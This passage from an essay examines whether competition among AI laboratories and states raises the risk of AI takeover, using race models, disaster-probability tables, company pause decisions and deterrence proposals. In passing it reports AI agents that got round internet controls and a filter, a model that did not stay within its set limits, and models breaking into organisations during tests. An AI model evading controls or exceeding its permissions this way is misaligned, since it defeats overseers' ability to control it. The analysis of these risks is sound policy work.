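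Polborn uses the example of the wartime race between the United States and Germany to build an atomic bomb. Some physicists feared that an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, at first thought accepting Nazi rule was better than risking the end of humanity. He later said he would stop if the risk was above about three in a million, and the project continued because calculations put the risk slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision a fantasy. Bomb designers later built a hydrogen bomb two and a half times as powerful as they had calculated.

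### How much safety a month's delay must buy

The three laboratories in Gan's scenario choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable before it surpasses human scientists. If they go slowly, safety researchers have more time to learn. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. But going slowly also means the laboratories run dangerous systems for longer, so delay would increase the danger if safety researchers learned nothing.

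Let V be the amount of hazard, added up over the whole period, that would disappear if every laboratory took a month longer. A laboratory deciding whether to wait alone compares three quantities:

- Arriving a month sooner is worth r to it, because it prefers profit now to profit later.
- Arriving sooner also improves its chance of winning the market's main prize, which is worth κ(N − 1)π/N. Here N is the number of laboratories, π is the prize's share of everything they stand to gain, and κ measures how much a head start helps.
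- Waiting alone removes only V/N of the hazard, because the other laboratories do not slow down.

It therefore accepts the delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

In Gan's main example, r is 0.25% a month, π is one half, and a year's lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. With three laboratories, the right-hand side totals about 8.3%, of which 0.25% comes from impatience, 0.50% from the danger to the others that each laboratory ignores, and 7.5% from the prize. If the chance of disaster is 75%, removing that much hazard would lower it to about 73%.

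Under a common rule, all the laboratories wait together and none loses its place, so a month's delay has to reduce the risk by only 0.25% for them to accept it. That is one thirty-third of the reduction they would require without the rule.

| Situation | Hazard a month's delay must remove | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
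| Two laboratories race | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four race | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Five race | 12.5% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 75% is an input to the model. Gan took it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set κ so that three racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability. The model can therefore show how different rules would change the risk from that starting point, but not that racing is this dangerous.

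The result is the same with four laboratories as with five because both cases have already reached the maximum, with the remaining 5% of computing power reserved for safety. With one laboratory, the formula gives 0.25%, the same as the common rule, so a greedy monopolist would go just as slowly as under that rule.

The table assumes that more laboratories increase the risk only by hurrying. If each new laboratory also added a risk of its own, laboratories might spend less on capability as their number grew, but in Gan's calculations for one to five laboratories, the total risk still rises.

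### Whether the prize or the uncounted harm matters more

The laboratories in this model hurry because they want the prize and because each ignores the danger its haste creates for the others. The share of the risk attributed to each of these two causes depends on which one Gan removes first.

If a lottery decides who gets the prize, so that arriving early no longer helps, the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 12%. If each laboratory then also considers the danger to the others, the chance falls to 6%. Calculated in this order, the lottery accounts for 63 of the 69 percentage points by which the risk falls.

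If the laboratories first take the danger to the others into account but still compete for the prize, the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 33%. Removing the prize then lowers it to 6%, so the prize accounts for only 27 percentage points.

The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. Arriving a month sooner is worth 2.75% to each laboratory, including 2.5% from the prize. Each laboratory also ignores the danger to the other two, so it acts as if that gain were three times as large relative to the danger, which gives the 8.3%. With only one cause, the laboratories would spend at most 3.1% of their computing power on capability, compared with 50% with both.

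Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of disaster at full speed, a figure based on one group's forecast of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100.

| Share of the extra risk from racing that the prize explains | 75% scenario | 25% scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Prize removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Prize removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

If AI is less dangerous, the extra risk is smaller, but the uncounted harm explains a larger share of it. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ makes the laboratories spend half their computing power on capability, because they would spend more than that even without a prize. This is a serious limit, since Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those estimates do not assume full speed.

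In this model, a smaller prize makes the race much safer. Cutting the prize from half to a quarter of what the laboratories stand to gain lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 49%. Halving the value of a head start has the same effect, because only the product of κ and π matters. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, likewise find that races between states are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide the winner.

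The size of the prize is uncertain. RAND, an American research organization, contrasts two views of what an early lead in artificial general intelligence would bring. In one view, rivals invest and imitate until they catch up, as they have with earlier technologies. In the other, the leader could stay ahead permanently. Developers act on what they expect, so they may race for a permanent lead even if nobody can get one. Evidence that leads fade would make rushing less attractive, even without a new law.

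### Restraint, open publication and the White House Accord

According to UChicago Harris's account of the race model, if one firm could convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's main example, they slow down only a little. When one of the three laboratories cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the others reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of disaster falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of the one that the common rule would bring.

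How rivals respond when one laboratory slows down also depends on how many there are. If one of two laboratories slows slightly, the other always slows too. If one of five does, the others slow only if the prize is more than 15 times as valuable as what a losing laboratory keeps, and otherwise they speed up. A promise of restraint may therefore be most useful when there are few developers and the prize is large.

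If every laboratory immediately published all its discoveries about making AI more capable, each would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. None could get ahead, so none would gain from being first. Each laboratory's work would also advance all of them equally, so the laboratory would weigh the full danger of that work against the benefit of arriving sooner. Countries grant patents for the opposite purpose, to encourage invention by letting inventors keep an advantage.

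Publication would restrain laboratories less in practice than in Gan's model. A selfish laboratory would have a strong incentive to keep its best ideas secret and to publish the rest late, since a six-month delay would give it a six-month head start. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read whatever the laboratories published. In Polborn's model, the most reckless developer determines the risk for everyone, so helping more developers catch up could be dangerous if one of them cared less about avoiding a disaster.

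Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a voluntary agreement among AI and chip companies to audit their safety controls. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each laboratory would still refuse a month's delay that removed less than 8.3% of the hazard, and none would slow down.

The accord could still reduce the danger if it led to more safety work. If every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to about 54%, even with all the rest used for capability. But the accord does not require this increase. The same share under a common rule would lower the chance to about 4%.

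Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If researchers learned 25% faster and the laboratories did not speed up, the chance of disaster would fall to 63%. But the laboratories would use some of the extra safety to go faster, so the chance would be 66% rather than 63%. The model cannot show how well the audits would work.

Like the teams in the 2013 model, the laboratories in Gan's model choose once and cannot respond to later events. They also earn nothing from customers along the way. The exact numbers deserve little confidence, but a common rule works much better than one laboratory's restraint in every case he reports.

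### Launching too early or waiting for a rival's mistake

A race can also lead firms to release an AI before they finish testing it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can launch immediately or spend a period testing first. If the first firm to launch has an AI that proves safe, it keeps more than half the market after its rival enters.

Suppose a safe AI earns $10 billion in each of two periods, and an unsafe one costs its developer $12 billion before the developer withdraws it. Each AI has a 50% chance of being unsafe, and testing would show for certain whether it is. So launching now loses an average of $1 billion in the first period. If both firms launch now, they share the market and the damages equally. A firm that launches first keeps 80% of the market.

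Going first pays off when both AIs turn out to be safe, because the firm then earns $8 billion in the second period instead of $5 billion. What happens depends on how similar the two AIs are:

- If they are so alike that both are safe or neither is, the extra $3 billion comes half the time and is worth $1.5 billion on average. That is more than the $1 billion loss, so each firm launches immediately, whatever the other does.
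- If their risks are unrelated, both are safe only a quarter of the time, and going first is worth $0.75 billion. Neither firm would launch early alone. But if its rival launches now, a firm that joins in bears only half of the $1 billion loss, so it launches too.

In both cases, the firms would earn more if both waited. When the risks are unrelated, both waiting is also an equilibrium, so the firms could both wait if each trusted the other to do so. Choi and colleagues call the rush in that case a race driven by the fear of missing out.

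Similar AI systems are more dangerous than dissimilar ones because their shared flaws make them worse at keeping one another in check, and because their developers have more reason to launch them early.

Competition can also make firms wait. If two AIs are very similar and tests are poor, a firm can learn whether its own AI is safe by watching what happens to its rival's. Each firm then hopes the other will launch first, and sometimes neither does, even when launching both AIs would earn the firms more in total. In the general version of the model, firms launch too early when the chance of an unsafe AI is fairly low, and wait too long when it is higher. When it is higher still, no firm would launch early even without competition.

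This waiting gives little protection against a takeover. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a failure harms society and the firm responsible, which withdraws its product. The firm that waited survives, learns from the failure and may have the market to itself. After a takeover, nobody could withdraw the AI, and the firm that waited would lose everything too.

### The dangers of a monopoly

A monopoly would end the race, but the firm still might not bear all the harm its AI does to others. Choi and colleagues find that a monopolist launches at the right time for society only if it is liable for D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm from an unsafe AI and C is customers' benefit divided by the firm's profit. If the harm is $60 billion and customers gain twice as much as the firm, the right liability is $20 billion. For a takeover, the right liability would be far more than any firm could pay.

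Faults in a monopolist's AI might also go unnoticed for longer. No competitor would have a commercial reason to look for them, and customers would have no other system to compare its answers with. If banks, hospitals and power companies all relied on one model, a single flaw could disrupt them all at once. Choi and colleagues cite this as a known risk of a market with few AI developers.

Whoever controlled the only very capable AI could also use it to seize power, with no comparable system to resist them. Forethought's *Our research*, a summary of the organization's work, recommends that governments oversee the most advanced AI projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which is possible only if several exist.

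The effect of a monopoly also depends on how it forms. If two laboratories merge, the race between them ends. But if they compete and each expects the winner to become a monopolist, the prize is larger and both have more reason to hurry.

UChicago Harris reports another possibility from the race model, a government-backed project that puts safety ahead of speed. Such a project could develop the technology more safely and encourage private firms to be more careful, but it would also give a government control of very capable AI.

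None of these models includes the possibility that rivals' AI systems could stop a takeover. In the table of invented numbers near the start, a deployed misaligned system succeeded 25% of the time under a monopoly and 10% of the time under competition with strong mutual checks. With those numbers, a monopoly would be safer only if its chance of deploying such a system were less than 40% of the chance under competition.

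If the risks in Gan's model stand for the chance of deployment, a monopoly easily passes this test. In his 25% scenario, slowing from the pace of three racing laboratories to that of a monopolist lowers the risk more than sixfold, to about 4%. In the 75% scenario, cutting the number of racing laboratories from five to two lowers the risk only from 81% to 53%. Five would therefore be safer than two if the three extra laboratories reduced a misaligned system's chance of success by more than about a third.

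If several laboratories followed a common rule, they could move at a monopolist's pace and still have the protection that rivals might provide. But competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings may raise concerns under it. He argues that the law should treat limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but accepts that his model does not prove an exemption would be harmless.

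## How the leading AI companies have behaved under competition

The leading AI companies have weakened some of their safety promises, but they have also delayed or withheld some of their models. If selfishness protects people from a takeover, a company would hold back a system that might disobey it, whatever its rivals do. If the pressure to race is stronger, companies would hold back rarely and briefly, make their promises depend on what their rivals do, and ask for a rule that binds everyone.

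### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people might use the company's upcoming model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which retells reporting by Bloomberg, competitors were hurrying to release their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei ordered more tests anyway, a decision he called painful. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

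Anthropic already had rules for such cases in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make biological weapons, the company had to protect it better against theft and block dangerous answers. If the company couldn't do so immediately, it had to take temporary measures, such as weakening the model or postponing its release.

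Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had actually changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly.

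If the racing argument is right, we should expect exceptions like these. Anthropic's applies when rivals are close. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, that is when the danger is highest if all the competitors know one another's capabilities. The change is harder to explain with the argument from selfishness. If unsafe systems were simply bad products, a company would give up little by promising not to develop them and would have no reason to drop the promise.

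Anthropic's defenders say that stopping alone would leave the work to less careful companies. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives an example in which AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60% if a competitor does. If Anthropic has an even chance of finishing first, continuing looks better, because the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%, compared with 60% if it stops.

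But this assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make its competitors less careful. If it made them hurry so much that their 60% fell to 40%, the overall chance would be 60% whether Anthropic continued or stopped. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that a leading company can do more to improve others' safety practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

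### Pauses, delays and a shelved model

The table lists the main occasions on which OpenAI and Anthropic held back.

| Decision | What came before it | What the company held back |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | A warning from safety staff | Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, during almost a week of tests |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August |
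| OpenAI, September 2026 | Agents that got round internet controls or probed government websites | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Internal tests and researchers' concerns | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No incident, according to Amodei | The first stage of training its next model, for at least six weeks |

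OpenAI made all three decisions after problems had become visible. The August pause covered training meant to prepare models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run.

News reports differ on what prompted the September pause. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had slipped past a filter and questioned an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The pause applied only to OpenAI's most capable models, so the company could still work on others.

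OpenAI later wrote that this pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security after the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence in this record for the argument from selfishness. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set for it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's own researchers had voiced concerns. A disobedient model is a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason not to release it. But OpenAI could see the fault, so we can infer little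 from this case about what a company would do with a model that behaved well in every test.

A company can also keep quiet about faults that outsiders haven't noticed, and customers can't punish it for carelessness they don't hear about. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026 during a test of its cybersecurity skills, and that Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic, by contrast, reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced in July that Claude had broken into three organizations.

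### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous collection of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to an Associated Press story in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

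Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months and nobody else slowed down, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a complete six-week halt would lose about as much progress as a twelve-week halt would have a year earlier.

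Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the pause, which Amodei said would make up for part of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company also released new models on 22 September and 9 November, as the sceptical blog post Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes. But Anthropic had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and was moving more than 100 others, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

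In the simplest form of the racing argument, a company would never delay its next model without an incident or an agreement, so this decision is evidence against it. The decision fits better with *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which firms that can watch one another sometimes slow down together. The commenter who defends Anthropic thinks safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn, which would have reduced the competitive disadvantage of waiting.

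Part of the delay also has a selfish explanation. Anthropic spends heavily on its models, and a competitor who stole the weights would get those models for almost nothing. A company that cared only about profit would therefore also pay for better security. It would have less reason to spend the time on alignment beyond what customers could notice.

Anthropic may have given up more through another, longer delay than through the six-week one. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and so probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This delay is less likely to have been a publicity exercise, because it was longer and the company explained it only months afterwards, though Amodei's word is again the main evidence for how much Anthropic lost.

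### Whether anyone can check a pause

A pause can encourage rivals to slow down only if they believe it is real. Another commenter on LessWrong asks whether the pause was part of Anthropic's normal cycle, since the company might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Someone replies that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public.

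Tech Trenches similarly objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining begins. However, the company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus of 26 October, where it warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic really delayed something.

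Anthropic's shares, which first traded on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay. The rise is poor evidence about what the delay cost. Investors may have seen the delay as harmless or even as good advertising, but those who had read the prospectus already knew about it, and Tech Trenches notes that funds had to buy the shares that day because Anthropic was joining a major stock index.

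Outside evaluators could settle some of these doubts. In September, Anthropic promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and OpenAI promised the same. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the promise but thinks neither company has fully kept it, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic that autumn, but Tech Trenches says Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR found most informative.

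Competition makes pauses harder to verify, because the records that would prove a pause are also useful to rivals. A company could avoid much of this problem by letting an evaluator read the records and publish only whether the company had kept its schedule.

### What staff and executives ask for

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatures. It warns that automated AI research could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It also makes the racing argument by saying that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

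The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so some of them could slow down their own companies. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and signing did not commit their employers to anything. The statement is good evidence that insiders think AI companies are racing, but it gives little reason to believe they would give anything up to end the race.

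According to an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan, many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for going slower. AI has begun to speed up the development of more AI, and the Hugging Face attack convinced him that a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage. He proposes three steps:

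- Companies take in outside evaluators, who check whether they keep their safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He says pacing does not mean halting training. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

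In his November essay, he calls for a law because he does not think anyone should rely on technology companies to regulate themselves. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and outside evaluators would work inside companies. The law would also slow the use of AI to build its successors, and block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match.

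Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, with an exception for safety work. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which work counts as safety, and that nobody seems to check. The wait would have to be 60 to 90 days to slow AI's work on its successors. If a company finished a much more capable model every 50 days, even a 60-day wait would keep its research always at least one model behind.

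### Competing to be safer

Amodei also believes that competition can improve safety, and calls this a "race to the top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates.

This could work for practices that candidates can see and care about. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators, made soon after Anthropic's, may be an example, although the Hugging Face attack had given OpenAI another reason to make it. But Amodei is describing his own company's success, and thezvi suspects that some candidates praise its safety practices because they want the job. Competition for staff also gives companies a reason to offer the most advanced models to work on, which encourages them to race to build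 those models. Thezvi thinks Anthropic is competing on both safety practices and model capabilities, and drawing its rivals into doing the same.

### OpenAI's proposed limit on intelligence

Hours after Amodei's November essay, Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a post that proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods improved. To pass each one, a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor what its models do.

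OpenAI says in a post that it wants many companies to succeed "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner", according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Common standards would keep careful companies from losing out to careless ones. OpenAI complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

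To measure intelligence, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If the model always gives the correct piece a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. A better model might give it one in five, for a perplexity of 5.

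Different companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged. One reason is that developers divide text into pieces differently. A model that gives a word a probability of 1 in 100 has a perplexity of 100 on that word. A model that splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1 in 10 predicts the word equally well but has a perplexity of 10. Pachocki also admits that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A model could therefore become much better at carrying out a takeover without reaching the next limit.

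Diario TI also notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei would leave these decisions to the law and a government agency. Without those answers, OpenAI's limit would still depend on each company being willing to stop while others continued.

### The White House Accord

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, with Brockman for OpenAI, had already signed the voluntary White House Accord with President Donald Trump on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text. Each company agreed to:

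- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they do not break into computer systems;
- give an internal team the power to check these controls and fix problems;
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

The companies will also meet to set standards, and the text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. A company could choose a lenient auditor, and an auditor might be lenient to keep its client.

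Both arguments can explain why the companies signed. The audits may reassure customers; Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said they should give people more confidence in the technology. And because the accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI, none had to fall behind its rivals by signing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president himself described the approach as self-policing. According to Axios, the eleven weeks between Amodei's September and November essays passed with no new laws and no real enforcement.

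### Sincere warnings and profitable rules

Some critics share Andreessen's suspicion that large companies want regulation to keep out competitors, a tactic economists call regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". After Amodei's November essay, Sacks argued that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of the proposed rules, but that they would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use.

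Fixed costs favour large companies. If audits and evaluators cost $100 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on them, while a start-up with $200 million would spend half. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei's proposed law would apply only to laboratories at or near the frontier, which would avoid much of this problem. A business that adapted a small model would be exempt, but a new company trying to catch up with Anthropic, the kind of competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear, would have to pay.

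The journalist Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it" and that their dispute with the White House reflects a real disagreement about the technology. He also reports a criticism from the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but says that building AI anyway makes it seem acceptable for everyone. UA.News cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that real regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI rules openly.

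The sceptics have better evidence in a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which Politico reported on in October 2026. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state rules, including, critics said, parts of a California law that Anthropic had supported. Two days after the full text appeared, an Anthropic official said the company would revise the language on state laws.

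The draft's requirements were much weaker than those in Amodei's November essay. Perhaps Anthropic wanted weak rules and better publicity, or perhaps it thought Congress would not pass anything tougher. The essay contains some evidence against pure self-interest. Amodei wants states to remain free to impose stricter rules, and he says that obeying the new law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation only for its own benefit would have good reason to ask for protection from both stricter state rules and lawsuits.

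Sincerity and profit are compatible. A company with excellent security may honestly want a law that requires it and also enjoy watching its competitors pay to catch up. Its motives matter most when they point in different directions, so the best evidence would come from decisions in which safety clearly costs the company money:

- whether Anthropic extends its delay in January if its safety work is unfinished and OpenAI is about to overtake it;
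- whether companies lobby in private for the rules they support in public;
- whether they accept limits that would bind them more tightly than their competitors;
- whether they let evaluators publish findings that would hurt sales.

Even a sincere company might fail some of these tests, because it could believe that it is the most careful developer and that falling behind would therefore make the world less safe. A binding law would make sincerity matter less, since it would restrain companies whether or not they were sincere.

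### How experts rate the danger from competition

Experts outside the companies also consider competition dangerous. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over the following five years. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Its three rounds took place in late 2025, before the incidents and pauses of 2026.

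Assuming that organizations and governments added no new protections, the experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with AI with dangerous capabilities for the highest rating of any risk. They put the chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe at 16.6%, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. With practical protections in place, their estimate for competition fell to between 5% and 10%.

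These estimates concern catastrophes in general, not AI takeover specifically. A catastrophe in the study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The researchers also defined competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of unsafe releases, so the experts were judging how much harm such a race might do, not whether competition makes companies careless.

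The experts were also worried about the concentration of power, which might replace competition. They placed it among the five most severe risks and gave it a more than 10% chance of leading to catastrophe even with the practical protections in place. Saeri and colleagues did not ask whether several companies in a race would be safer than one company with no rivals.

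## Whether rivalry between states adds to the danger or limits it

A government could impose the binding rule that many companies ask for, because it can stop any firm on its territory. But it might hesitate if a rival government let its own firms continue. States want security more than profit, and no court can make them keep their promises to each other.

A government has more to lose than a firm does. The trillion-dollar firm in the earlier example had $500 billion to gain and would launch its AI at any risk of disaster below one in three. If its government also counted the lives of 340 million citizens at $1 million each, it would allow the launch only at a risk below about 1 in 700. That limit is still more than twenty times as high as it would be for someone who counted every life on Earth.

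Fear of a rival can undo most of this caution. Suppose the government expects that holding back would let a rival win, at a cost to the country of Z. It should then allow the launch if

p < (G + Z)/(G + V + H),

where p is the risk of disaster, G is the gain from a safe launch, V is what the firm is worth now, and H is the harm to citizens. If Z is $100 trillion, the limit rises from 1 in 700 to 29%, almost as high as the selfish firm's. The government cares about its citizens as much as before, but it now expects defeat to cost them far more.

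### Why a government might stop a takeover

Governments have long experience of guarding their power. They vet their officers, watch their generals and break up groups that might challenge them, and they could treat an AI system that began acquiring money and weapons the same way. They can also act on their suspicions, because a government alone decides whether any company within its borders uses a system. The manager in the earlier example shut down his AI system only when he had the same control over every company's use of it.

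An AI takeover that began in one country would threaten other governments too, so each has a selfish reason to watch what the others build. Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in November 2026 that their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi could mean this out of self-interest, because a ruling party that tolerates no rivals would be unlikely to accept an AI as one. But the same self-interest makes governments want powerful AI of their own for policing and war.

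### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes a system of deterrence based on this self-interest. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this system, a state would not try to dominate the others through AI because it would expect them to sabotage the attempt. Rivals could start by spying, move on to cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. To make the system more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states make clear what would provoke an attack and build data centres far from cities.

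Nobody can sue a great power for recklessly launching an AI system, but the threat of punishment by a rival could partly make up for the lack of a court. The rival could act purely out of self-interest, to protect itself from defeat and from another state's accident.

The main difficulty is knowing when to attack. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but AI improves gradually, in data centers that also serve ordinary customers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 large training runs are bids for dominance, and spies flag 90% of those along with 10% of the harmless ones. They would flag 45 dangerous runs and 95 harmless ones. A state that attacked every flagged run would usually attack a harmless one, but if it waited for better evidence, it might act too late.

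Sabotage also mostly just delays a project. The target can rebuild, hide its next project and let in fewer outsiders, which would make the project's safety harder to check. If it expected an attack within months, it would have a reason to finish before the attack came. And bombing the data centres of a country with nuclear weapons could escalate into a far worse war.

Deterrence can work even when an attack might fail. If rivals had a 50% chance of wrecking a $400 billion project, its government might prefer to negotiate. But a government that feared conquest might accept the expected loss of $200 billion. The threat of attack also does little to prevent a gradual loss of control, because a state that slowly hands its own decisions to AI systems gives its rivals no obvious reason to attack.

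### Whether the reasons for racing are reasons to stop

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. People who want the United States to race often assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption and argue that it makes racing extremely dangerous:

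- A rival that was about to lose would have good reason to attack first, so racing raises the risk of war.
- A system powerful enough to defeat another great power might be too powerful for its own makers to control, especially if they had hurried.
- Whoever controlled the system could escape every check on their power at home, so winning might destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

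They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

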